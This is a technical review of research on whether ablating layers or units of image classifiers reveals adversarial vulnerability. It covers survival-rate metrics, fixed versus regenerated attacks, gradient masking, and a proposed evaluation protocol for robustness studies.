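No independent group appears to have repeated either ablation experiment. Meyes and colleagues ablated every convolutional layer of a VGG-19, but they used ImageNet and measured only clean accuracy. Several other studies test parts of the argument with different networks or interventions.

The closest support comes from *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022), which removed individual filters from the first convolutional layer of three ResNets, including networks trained on CIFAR-10. The filters whose removal affected performance most were also those whose outputs FGSM changed most. This resembles the link between ablation and ANS, except that the filters are all at the same depth. But the paper then improved robustness by amplifying these fragile filters and removing information from the least important ones. QUANOS does roughly the opposite, giving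 the most sensitive layers the lowest precision.

Evidence about which layers are most susceptible is less consistent. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023) used Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that influence a network's output, to trace attacks through VGG-16. The most susceptible layers were the eighth and eleventh of its thirteen convolutional layers, well after the early peaks in Panda's network. Some attacked images fooled the network even though Grad-CAM showed little or no disturbance in most or all layers. Zhang and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose towards the end of VGG-16. Because the measures and attacks differ, these results do not refute Panda's profile, but they give no reason to expect early peaks in VGG networks generally.

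Another approach is to remove the attack's effect from a layer and see whether accuracy recovers. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2019) did this one layer at a time, repairing the half of the layer's feature maps ranked most susceptible. An attack had lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 69% to 25% on a sample of ImageNet pictures. The repair brought accuracy back to at least about 58%, which is 84% of the original, and the results were similar for most layers. This would be expected, because the disturbance has to pass through every layer, so a repair at any one of them can stop much of it.

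*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) found that neutralising an attack's effect in only the first layer of a vision transformer gave high accuracy, and that treating more layers after it changed little. When the researchers started from the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy stayed near zero until they included much earlier layers. They attribute the benefit of early treatment to stopping the disturbance before it spreads, so the first layer could be the best place to intervene because of its position, even if its own activations changed little.

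## How to read accuracy under attack once the network has been altered

Ablation can lower adversarial accuracy by making the network worse at recognising images in general, or by making the images it still recognises easier to attack. An ablation curve drawn only from attacked images does not separate these two effects. In Sterneck and colleagues' VGG-19, for instance, clean accuracy fell in much the same pattern as accuracy under attack.

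### Clean accuracy and survival rate

To separate the two effects, count an image as correctly classified under attack only if the network also classifies the clean version correctly. Papers differ on whether they require this, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. With the requirement in place,

$$\text{adversarial accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times\text{survival rate}$$

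where the survival rate is the share of the correctly classified clean images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose an intact network has 94% clean and 40% adversarial accuracy, and a researcher ablates part of one layer at a time:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Survival rate | Clean minus adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 94% | 40% | 0.43 | 54 points |
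| Layer A ablated | 47% | 20% | 0.43 | 27 points |
| Layer B ablated | 90% | 20% | 0.22 | 70 points |
| Layer C ablated | 85% | 50% | 0.59 | 35 points |

Ablating layer A or layer B halves adversarial accuracy, so the two layers can't be told apart on a curve of adversarial accuracy. Ablating layer A leaves the survival rate at 0.43, which means that adversarial accuracy falls only because clean accuracy does. Ablating layer B barely reduces clean accuracy, but the attack then succeeds on far more of the images that the network classifies correctly when clean. Ablating layer C makes the network more robust but somewhat reduces clean accuracy.

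Ablating layer A gives the most robust network of the four by Panda's adversarial loss (last column), but an image that the network classifies correctly is no more likely to stay correctly classified under attack than it was before the ablation.

The survival rate can also mislead, because ablation changes which images it covers. For example, the intact network might classify 94 of 100 images correctly when clean and 40 under attack. Ablation might first lose the images that the network only just classified correctly, which tend to be the ones an attack can flip. If 47 images remain, including all 40 robust ones, the survival rate rises to 0.85 even though no image has become harder to attack. Comparing the two networks only on images that both classify correctly when clean avoids this problem. The intact network also has a survival rate of 0.85 on those 47 images, so the apparent gain disappears.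 The same comparison could reveal a real loss of robustness where the overall rate is unchanged, as for layer A.

The survival rate stops being meaningful at the end of the curve, where a whole layer is silenced. In a network without skip connections, clean and adversarial accuracy are then both 10%, so the survival rate is 1.

### Fixed and regenerated attacks

A researcher can make the attacked images before or after the ablation. For a fixed attack, the researcher runs PGD once on the intact network and tests every ablated network on the resulting images. For a regenerated attack, the researcher ablates first, then runs PGD from the clean images using the ablated network's gradients, and repeats this for every layer, share of units and random draw. With 16 layers, ten shares and ten draws, that means 1,600 attacks on the test set instead of one.

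A fixed attack tests whether changes designed for one network transfer to another. A regenerated attack searches for the worst case of the altered network itself. The difference is easy to calculate for FGSM and small changes, where the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. If $g$ is the gradient before ablation and $g'$ the gradient after it, the altered network's loss rises by

$$\epsilon\sum_i g'_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\ \text{ (fixed)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \epsilon\sum_i |g'_i|\ \text{ (regenerated)}$$

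The regenerated attack is always at least as harmful in this approximation. Here is an example with three pixel values and the same clean loss in all three networks:

| Network | Gradient | Rise in loss, fixed attack | Rise in loss, regenerated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (3, −2, 1) | 6ε | 6ε |
| Layer D ablated | (3, 2, −1) | 0 | 6ε |
| Layer E ablated | (1, −1, 1) | 3ε | 3ε |

The fixed and regenerated attacks give opposite rankings of layers D and E. Under the fixed attack, ablating D appears to make the network immune, while ablating E only halves the harm. When the attack is regenerated, ablating D gives no benefit, and ablating E gives the more robust network.

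The difference can be just as large in trained networks. O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, removed weights from four kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, including a VGG. Their method removes the weights with the highest gradients on attacked images, then trains the remaining weights for 40 more epochs. When they applied it across the whole network, accuracy on attacked images made for the unpruned network was never far below clean accuracy, even with 31 of every 32 weights removed. When they made new attacked images on the pruned networks, none of the pruning methods they tried kept accuracy high enough to count as a defence.

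Adding a component can have the same effect as removing weights. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) tested an ImageNet classifier with a "denoiser", a small network that cleans up each picture before classification. Accuracy was 75% on adversarial images made for the classifier alone and 0% on those made for the whole system, at an epsilon of just 2/255. They note that a network with no real robustness can score anywhere between zero and its clean accuracy on images made for another network, depending on how similar the two networks are.

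Whether attacks are fixed or regenerated probably matters less when the alteration is mild. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) found in *To Compress or Not to Compress* that attacked images still transferred between intact and pruned networks, though marginally less when pruning was heavy. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) used images made on a ResNet50 to attack other kinds of network and found no significant difference between the pruned and unpruned versions. Fixed and regenerated attacks may therefore give similar accuracy at the start of an ablation curve and diverge later, as the altered network becomes less like the original.

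A fixed set of adversarial images is still useful for studying how a given perturbation passes through the network, because the images stay the same across ablations. But showing that ablation has made a network more robust requires regenerating the attack against the ablated network.

### The floor effect

An ordinary network has little adversarial accuracy for ablation to remove. The undefended ImageNet classifier that Uesato and colleagues tested, for example, had 0% accuracy under attack even at a perturbation size of 2/255. Ablating any layer of such a network cannot lower its adversarial accuracy further, so this measure cannot distinguish the most vulnerable layer from the least vulnerable one.

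In a CIFAR-10 classifier without skip connections, accuracy under attack starts near zero and must rise to 10%, the level of chance, by the time a whole layer is ablated, because the output then no longer depends on the input. A gain of a few points after partial ablation may therefore mean only that the output depends less on the input.

When accuracy under attack is near zero, using fewer attack steps raises it, but the result then depends partly on how hard it is to find adversarial examples for the altered network. Lowering epsilon while keeping the search thorough is better, because the result still estimates worst-case accuracy. Another option is to find the smallest epsilon that fools the network on each image. If ablation lowers the median of these values from 0.8/255 to 0.4/255, the network has become much easier to attack, even though its accuracy at 8/255 is about zero before and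 after.

An adversarially trained network also has high enough accuracy under attack for ablation to lower it, but the results may not apply to an ordinary network, which may use its layers differently.

### Gradient masking

Even an attack regenerated for the altered network can overstate its robustness. The attack finds the most harmful change to an image only if the network's gradients point towards that change. When they don't, the network can seem robust although harmful changes still exist, a problem called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference relied on gradient masking. It describes three causes: gradients that are missing or wrong, vary at random, or vanish or explode over a very long chain of calculations.

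Masking can be accidental. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) cites work by Galloway and colleagues in which rounding a network's weights and activations to one bit masked its gradients. Ablation could also mask gradients through ReLU. If zeroing part of a layer lowers a later unit's input to −0.1, the unit's output and gradient are both zero. A change to the pixels that raised the input by 0.3 would switch the unit on and might alter the label, but the gradient gives PGD no indication of this. If ablation switches off most of a later layer, PGD may barely move from its starting point.

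Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- a single-step attack does more damage than one with many steps;
- an attack without access to the gradients does more damage than one with access;
- an attack with no limit on epsilon still fails on some images;
- random changes fool the network where gradient-based attacks do not;
- raising epsilon does not raise the attack's success.

When nearly all of the network is ablated, accuracy stays near 10% under any attack, so the third sign can appear without masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that gradients can be masked even when none of the five signs appears. They focus on defences that add random noise to the network.

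Uesato and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD and with a gradient-free method, which estimates the slope of the loss from the network's outputs alone. For only 0.2% of images, the gradient-free method succeeded where PGD had failed, which suggests that PGD's gradients were reliable.

### Stochastic Activation Pruning

The clearest warning for ablation experiments comes from a defence that silences activations at random. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. In a layer with $n$ activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$, the method (SAP) makes $n$ random draws, choosing activation $j$ each time with probability $p_j=|h_j|/\sum_k|h_k|$. It keeps every activation that comes up at least once, which happens with probability

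$$q_j=1-(1-p_j)^n$$

SAP sets the activations it doesn't keep to zero and divides each kept activation by $q_j$, its chance of being kept, so that its average over many runs is unchanged. If the activations are (6, 3, 1, 0), the chances of keeping them are 97%, 76%, 34% and zero. Unlike in ordinary ablation, the units set to zero depend on the picture and are chosen again each time the network runs.

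Dhillon and colleagues applied SAP to a trained ResNet-20 without retraining it. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a gradient-based attack with four small steps and an epsilon of about 4/255. The last column is adversarial accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which approximates the survival rate.

| Network | Attack made on | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
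| Intact | Intact network | 89.8% | 31.0% | 0.35 |
| With SAP | Network with SAP | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.92 |
| With SAP | Intact network | 83.3% | 50.8% | 0.61 |

The fixed attack did far more damage to SAP than the regenerated attack, which made SAP look like an excellent defence. The fixed attack's images, made on the intact network, were also within the regenerated attack's limits, so the regenerated attack cannot have found the worst changes. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the difference to the attack on SAP being noisier and needing more computation. They had averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step.

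Athalye and colleagues attributed SAP's robustness to randomised gradients. They averaged the gradients over ten random draws per step, fixed a numerical fault in them and used a longer attack. They reported that accuracy fell to 9% at an epsilon of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the 2018 attack was tested on an incorrect version of SAP, which left out the original method's step of averaging the network's output over many random draws. Against a correct version, the attack mostly failed. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it produced the attacker's chosen wrong label on fewer than half of the images, while adversarial images made on the intact network did so 70% of the time.

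That result led to a better attack. Dhillon and Carlini ran each picture forward through the network with SAP but computed the gradient as if no activations had been dropped. Accuracy fell to 0.1% at an epsilon of 0.031. The 2018 conclusion was therefore right, even though the experiment behind it was flawed. Attacks on this altered network worked better with the intact network's gradients than with the altered network's own.

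Researchers can avoid this problem by drawing the random set of units once and keeping those same units ablated throughout the attack and the test. All the gradients then come from the same network. The researchers can repeat this with other random draws and average the accuracies.

### Faults in robust networks

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, measured both clean and adversarial accuracy as they increased the damage to a network with three convolutional layers that classifies handwritten digits. They first trained the network adversarially, pruned up to 80% of its weights and retrained it. They then simulated hardware faults by setting a growing share of the remaining weights to zero.

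These faults affect weights, not activations. Zeroing 40% of the weights at random leaves most units still responding to the picture, but distorts their weighted sums. The experiment also did not single out any layer, but it is useful here because it shows how the accuracies moved together. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent at an epsilon of 0.3, a common limit for these black-and-white digits. For the damaged networks, it also gives standard deviations over five runs.

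| Weights pruned | Faults | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 98.4 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 0.93 |
| None | 40% | 70.4 ± 31.1 | 59.2 ± 30.0 | 60.5 ± 29.5 | 0.86 |
| 40% | None | 98.3 | 93.9 | 91.3 | 0.93 |
| 40% | 40% | 93.6 ± 1.4 | 83.2 ± 5.3 | 81.1 ± 4.7 | 0.87 |
| 80% | None | 98.3 | 92.2 | 89.6 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 40% | 72.4 ± 17.0 | 57.8 ± 16.9 | 54.8 ± 17.8 | 0.76 |

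Dangarikar and Merkel say the three accuracies fall at a similar pace. In the unpruned network, PGD accuracy fell by about 31 points, mostly because clean accuracy fell. In the network with 40% of its weights pruned, it fell by only 10 points, and more than half of that drop came from a lower ratio of PGD accuracy to clean accuracy. A curve of PGD accuracy alone would not show this difference in cause.

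Finer comparisons are unreliable because the results vary so much between runs. With a standard deviation of 31 points over five runs, the uncertainty in the mean (its standard error) is about 14 points, and reducing that to 3 points would take more than a hundred runs. Clean and adversarial accuracy probably rose and fell together from run to run, since both depend on which weights failed. If so, averaging survival rates calculated separately for each run would give a steadier figure, but Dangarikar and Merkel do not report it.

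At 80% faults, all the networks were close to chance. The unpruned network scored 11.8% on clean images and 12.8% under FGSM, so dividing the second by the first gives an impossible survival rate of 1.08. An attack can turn a wrong answer into a right one by accident, so survival has to be counted image by image. Dangarikar and Merkel don't state whether they made new adversarial images after each round of faults.

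In one study, adversarially trained networks began to lose clean accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinary networks did. If ablation has a similar effect, using a robust network to avoid the floor effect in accuracy under attack would also change the ablation curve.

### A minimal protocol

Weak tests are common in research on altered networks. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024), a survey of 26 methods for pruning networks while preserving robustness, found that only nine had been tested with AutoAttack and that almost all had been evaluated at a single epsilon. The following steps, several adapted from the advice of Carlini and colleagues, would make an ablation curve measured under attack interpretable.

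1. Choose a network and an epsilon at which the intact survival rate is well away from both 0 and 1, for example between 0.3 and 0.7. Repeat the test at a smaller and a larger epsilon.
2. Draw the units to ablate at random and keep each draw fixed during the attack and the test. Start with ten draws per point on the curve, and add more where the results vary widely.
3. For every draw, record image by image whether the network is right on the clean version, on the version made for the intact network and on a version made for the ablated network. Report clean accuracy and the survival rate, along with both networks' survival rates on the images that both classify correctly when clean.
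4. Make the regenerated images with PGD from several random starting points, never with FGSM alone. Double the number of steps to check that accuracy stops falling. At 8/255, this can take anywhere from under 100 steps to about 1,000.
5. Add an attack that does not use gradients, such as Square Attack, and count an image as surviving only if it withstands every attack, including the fixed one. If the fixed or gradient-free attack often succeeds where PGD fails, repair the PGD attack before interpreting the curve, for instance by using the intact network's gradients.
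6. Test the ablated network on random noise of the same epsilon. If accuracy falls about as much as it does under attack, the network has become fragile to disturbances in general.
7. Publish the code and the trained networks. Dhillon and Carlini found the error in the SAP test only because both groups had released their code.

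## Whether a steep fall under attack shows that a layer is vulnerable

Sterneck and colleagues concluded from their VGG-19 curves that the layers with steep falls under attack are more susceptible to attack. With the missing links filled in, the argument runs:

1. Accuracy on attacked images falls steeply when a researcher ablates the layer.
2. The layer therefore contains more important directions than a layer with a gradual curve.
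3. A layer with more important directions is more open to attack.
4. The layer is therefore more vulnerable.

The first statement is a measurement. The others are inferences, and the best evidence on them comes from other networks.

### Important for what?

A steep fall in accuracy under attack shows that correct answers depend on the layer's units and that the layer has few others that can replace them. It doesn't show that this dependence has anything to do with attacks, since clean accuracy in Sterneck and colleagues' network fell in much the same pattern. Only a fall in the survival rate would connect the layer's directions to attacks in particular.

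"More important directions" can also mean either that each direction affects the classifier's output more or that more directions affect it. A steep random ablation curve is better evidence of the first, because ablating units at random easily destroys an output that depends on a few irreplaceable ones.

### Do more important directions help an attacker?

There is some evidence that they do when class information is spread over many units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, controlled this spread during training. They measured a feature map's class selectivity as

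$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its mean activation for the category that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean for all the others. A map that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. An extra term in the training loss raised or lowered the average selectivity of the whole network.

In three residual networks, lowering selectivity made accuracy fall further under FGSM and PGD but less under ordinary corruptions such as blur. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, it raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 13.5% to 17%. Leavitt and Morcos attribute the weakness under attack to a larger "attack surface". They argue that when more units carry class information, and units respond more consistently to small changes in the pixels, an attacker has more ways to change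 the answer. They also found that gradient masking did not fully explain the robustness of the selective networks.

This supports the third step of the argument only if "more important directions" means that more units carry class information. But spreading information over more units often makes some of them redundant, so accuracy falls more gradually as units are ablated. The more vulnerable network could then have the more gradual curve, whereas the argument depends on it having the steeper one. The experiment also compares whole networks that were trained differently, not layers within one network.

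Duplicating a layer's units, as in the earlier example, protects against random ablation, so it can turn a steep curve into a gradual one without changing how easy the network is to attack.

### The objection from the sign of the change

If a layer's units cause errors under attack, removing them should raise adversarial accuracy. If accuracy falls instead, the units were, on balance, supporting correct answers even under attack.

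In this example, three units each add to or subtract from the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The network classifies the image correctly when the margin is positive. The attacked image stays the same throughout.

| Unit | Contribution, clean image | Contribution, attacked image | Attacked margin without the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | −2 |
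| 2 | 1 | −3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 12 | 2 | |

Silencing unit 1 makes the network give the wrong answer, although the attack hardly changed that unit. Silencing unit 2 raises the margin from 2 to 5, because the attack had made that unit's contribution to the margin negative. An engineer looking for a weak point would want to find unit 2, but choosing the unit whose removal lowers adversarial accuracy would pick out unit 1.

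Real layers contain both helpful and harmful units. *CIFS* (2021), which proposes selecting channels by importance, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks in the layer before the final sums. On attacked images, adversarial training strengthened the channels that count towards the true category and weakened those that count against it. Random ablation removes helpful and harmful channels at the same rate. Accuracy under attack could therefore fall steeply even if a layer contains many channels that an attacker exploits, as long as the helpful ones matter more.

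### The reply: attacks use the directions that classify

Unit 3 in the table shows why the objection isn't conclusive. The attack cut this unit's contribution by 5 points, more than any other unit's, but the 1 point that remains still supports the right answer. Silencing the unit therefore lowers the margin, even though the attack worked mainly through it.

Such units should be common if an attack has to work through the same directions that the network uses to classify. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue that it does in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*. Their directions are patterns of pixel values, not directions in a hidden layer. For example, adding a faint diamond pattern to a picture of a deer made one CIFAR-10 network classify it as a frog, and the same pattern worked on most other pictures.

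To find these patterns, they moved pictures to the boundary between one category and the rest and measured how sharply the boundary curved in each direction. Moving a picture along a strongly curved direction changed the scores greatly, while moving it along a flat one changed them almost not at all. They then kept only the part of each picture that lay along a chosen set of directions. A fairly small number of strongly curved directions often preserved most of the network's accuracy, but the same number of flat directions preserved little.

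The changes made by several attacks, including FGSM, lay largely along the same directions. Jetley and colleagues also confined DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, to one set of directions at a time. DeepFool needed much larger changes to succeed when the directions were of little use for classification.

They tested the effect of removing directions by shrinking 2,000 ImageNet pictures and enlarging them again before an AlexNet classified them. This discards fine detail, and with it some of the directions that both the network and the attack used. They ran DeepFool on the network without the resizing step, so the attack was not adapted to the resizing, and then multiplied DeepFool's changes to the pictures by 3 or 10.

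| Width after shrinking | Clean accuracy | Labels changed by the attack | Changes tripled | Changes multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no shrinking) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.8% | 32.8% | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| 150 pixels | 53.5% | 35.6% | 77.9% | 95.7% |
| 100 pixels | 48.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 88.3% |

Shrinking the images to 200 pixels seems to block two-thirds of the attacks and lowers clean accuracy by 2 points. Most of that protection disappears when the changes are three times as large. Even changes ten times as large were at most about 2% of the shrunken images' Euclidean norm. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so its images lie just across the decision boundary, and almost any processing can push some of them back. When Jetley and colleagues designed the attack for the remaining directions, it was as effective as before.

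Removing useful directions thus lowered clean accuracy without making the network properly robust. This partly answers the sign objection, because a layer can be an attacker's main route even if ablating it lowers adversarial accuracy. But a steep fall under attack still doesn't show that a layer is vulnerable. If directions are open to attack because they are important for classification, the curve for clean images identifies the important layers just as well, and the curve under attack adds little. The harm from an attack also depends on how far the attacker can move the activations along each direction, which an ablation curve does not measure.

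The networks in these experiments were trained in the ordinary way. An adversarially trained network can classify using directions that are harder for an attacker to exploit, so importance and vulnerability may be less closely related in such a network.

### Pruning the units that the answer depends on most

Random ablation mixes harmful and helpful units, but a researcher can also choose which to remove. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, set out to make networks more robust by pruning their most sensitive units. They define sensitivity differently from ANS, as the smallest change to a unit's activation that alters the network's answer. For the 512 features that enter the final sums of a CIFAR-10 VGG-19, this has a simple formula:

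$$\Delta_i(x)=\frac{s_y-s_k}{w_{ik}-w_{iy}}$$

Here $s_y$ and $s_k$ are the scores of the true category and a rival, and $w_{iy}$ and $w_{ik}$ are the weights from unit $i$ to each of them. If the true category leads by 6 points and the weights differ by 2, changing the activation by 3 brings the scores level. $\Delta$ is the size of this change, so a unit with a small $\Delta$ is sensitive. ANS instead measures how far an attack actually moves the activations.

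An attacker can exploit sensitive units. Suri and Evans searched for changes to the image, within 8/255, that would move one chosen unit far enough to change the network's answer. In an ordinary VGG-19, targeting the single most sensitive unit fooled the network on 34.1% of images. Trying each of the 16 most sensitive units fooled it on 99.9%, the same as PGD. In two adversarially trained versions, the attack's success rate fell as $\Delta$ rose, for roughly the first 400 units.

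Yet removing the most sensitive 20% of units lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half of the units, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference to either. Suri and Evans found no amount of pruning that improved robustness while preserving accuracy, in ordinary or adversarially trained networks.

This is the clearest case of units that an attacker can exploit and that also support the right answer. For single units in the last hidden layer, importance and exposure to attack are therefore linked, as the third step of the argument claims. But the result also shows that a fall in adversarial accuracy is weak evidence of vulnerability. Suppose the intact network had 78% clean and 38% adversarial accuracy. Losses of 9 and 3 points would leave 69% and 35%, raising the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy from 0.49 to 0.51. The pruned network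 would be less accurate under attack but slightly less vulnerable relative to its clean accuracy.

Suri and Evans then trained a new VGG-19 with a penalty on sensitivity. Its clean accuracy was 92.9%. PGD at 8/255 fooled it on only 49.5% of pictures, but the attack on 16 single units fooled it on 66.9%. PGD had therefore missed many harmful changes, and the network was less robust than we would conclude from PGD alone.

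### Searching for the filters an attack relies on

Ablation can also have the sign that the objection demands. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, searched the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, for those that contributed most to an attack's success. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. For filter $i$ it is

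$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V(S_\pi\cup\{i\})-V(S_\pi)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is a random order of all the filters, $S_\pi$ is the set that comes before $i$ in that order, and $V(S)$ is the network's performance with only the filters in $S$ working. The other filters stay fixed at their mean outputs. The value averages the effect of a filter over many partly ablated networks, so it takes account of spare copies and of filters that work only in combination.

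For $V$ they used the attack's success rate minus clean accuracy. The attack was PGD with an epsilon of 16/255, aimed at a randomly chosen wrong category for each picture. Silencing the 16 filters with the highest values cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, about what chance would give with 1,000 categories. Clean accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. Silencing the 20 filters that mattered most for clean accuracy reduced clean accuracy to 8%, while silencing 20 random filters left it unchanged.

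These 16 filters look like the "culprits" that the sign objection requires, but the test used the original attack. Ghorbani and Zou state that a new white-box attack, designed with knowledge of the silenced filters, still defeats the network. The filters were therefore essential to the attack on one set of pictures, but not to attacks in general. Silencing them did make the network more resistant to attacks made on other kinds of network, reducing the success rate of those attacks by 37% on average.

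The filters' values in this test had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with their values for clean accuracy, which Ghorbani and Zou take as a sign that the filters interact differently with clean and attacked images. But the filters that help the attack and those that help clean accuracy probably overlap more than this correlation suggests. Because Shapley values are additive, each filter's value in this test is its contribution to the attack minus its contribution to clean accuracy, and this subtraction lowers the correlation. The correlation can stay positive only if filters that help clean accuracy also tend to help the attack, much as Jetley and colleagues would predict.

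### Masking a finished network

Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, silenced units in adversarially trained networks without retraining them, and tested this defence with attacks designed for it. They first measured how 50-step PGD changed activations in five CIFAR-10 networks. When an attack succeeded, the units most important to the true category lost 33% of their activation on average, and those important to the wrongly predicted category gained 33%. When an attack failed, the true category's units lost more, 48% on average, but the units for other categories did not gain.

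A large change in a layer is therefore not always harmful. The failed attacks changed the true category's units more than the successful attacks did, but they did not strengthen a competing category.

The defence is meant to block the shift towards a rival category. The network classifies the picture once, then again with only 50 units active in its last hidden layer, the ones most important to the first answer. One way to rank the units is to silence each in turn and measure how much the score for the first answer falls. The table shows results with this ranking for a wide residual network with 640 units in that layer. In the last column, a picture counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all nine attacks, six of which were made on the unmasked network.

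| Version | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 85.4% | 56.2% | 56.1% |
| Random mask | 85.2% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| Mask for the first answer | 85.3% | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| The same, with noise in the first run | 85.2% | 59.6% | 57.9% |

Under AutoAttack, masking alone appears to gain more than 2 points. The gain disappears under the nine attacks, because an image that fools the unmasked network makes the first answer wrong, and the mask then keeps the units for the wrong category. Adding random noise to the image in the first run makes that answer harder to corrupt and restores a gain of 1.8 points, while noise without a mask gains nothing.

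This is the best evidence here that silencing chosen units can make an already trained network more robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the same method raised one network's accuracy under the nine attacks by 0.9 points and left its clean accuracy unchanged at 64.1%. These results are a small exception to the claim by Jetley and colleagues that suppressing a network's response must reduce accuracy. But the gain depends on randomness, which makes attacks harder to carry out well. Kulkarni and Weng partly accounted for this by averaging gradients over 20 random draws.

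The mask also changes with the picture. A unit silenced for a cat may be one of the 50 that remain active for a truck, so the experiment doesn't identify units that are vulnerable for every picture.

### Training with suppressed channels

Other methods suppress channels during training, when the remaining weights can adapt. A gain therefore shows that the new network is better, but it does not show that the suppressed channels had made the old one vulnerable.

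In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) noticed that attacked images often activate channels that clean images of the same category rarely activate. They added a small classifier inside the network to learn a weight for how much each channel matters to each category, and multiplied each channel by its weight. They used the weights for the true category during training, and the weights for the category the small classifier predicts afterwards.

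They tested this with an adaptive attack, which raised the loss of the main network and the small classifier together. For a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 67.2% under CW, an attack that works on the margin between categories. Under AutoAttack it rose only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Most of the gain under CW evidently arose because CW failed to find image changes that would have caused errors.

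Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, rescale channels instead of silencing them. Their module, A3, divides a layer's channels into two groups with a learned mask. If $s_1$ is the layer's total activation and $s_2$ the total in the first group, it computes

$$f=\frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

and multiplies the first group by $1-f$ and the second by $f$. With totals of 100 and 20, $f$ is 0.66, so the first group keeps 34% of its activation and the second keeps 66%. During training, the module also produces an amplified version by multiplying the groups by $1+f$ and $2-f$. The training loss penalises the network if it does worse on the attacked picture with the weakened activations than with the amplified ones. Only the weakened version gives the final answer.

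Gonçalves and colleagues also retrained several earlier methods under the same conditions. These are results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Added to adversarial training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | 47.5% | 44.3% |
| Suppression by Bai and colleagues | 82.5% | 48.9% | 43.4% |
| Channel selection from *CIFS* | 80.6% | 49.5% | 43.7% |
| A3 by Gonçalves and colleagues | 84.4% | 57.0% | 47.3% |

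The two older methods raise accuracy under PGD but lower it under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues originally reported that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.6% to 47.4% for the same kind of network at the best point in training. Their method's benefit is apparently small enough to depend on the training set-up.

A3 gains 3 points under AutoAttack, less than a third of its gain under PGD. The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack grows from 3 points without a module to nearly 10 with A3, so PGD finds harmful changes less reliably in the network with the module. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, which makes the 3-point gain more credible, but it is a standard set of attacks, not one designed for A3.

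### Comparing layers

Most of these studies intervene in one late layer, so they provide little evidence about which layers are vulnerable. Two also tested other positions. Kulkarni and Weng kept only 50 channels active at four depths of a ResNet-18. In the standard design, that removes 14 of 64 channels at the shallowest position and 462 of 512 at the deepest. Masking the shallow layers still reduced clean accuracy much more, and adversarial accuracy fell with it. They attribute this to lost features rather than to a special weakness of early layers under attack.

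Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with their suppression module placed after different blocks. The last column of this table approximates the survival rate.

| Position of the module | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 84.3% | 46.5% | 0.55 |
| Block 2 | 71.9% | 40.3% | 0.56 |
| Block 3 | 83.1% | 47.8% | 0.58 |
| Block 4 | 86.8% | 48.9% | 0.56 |

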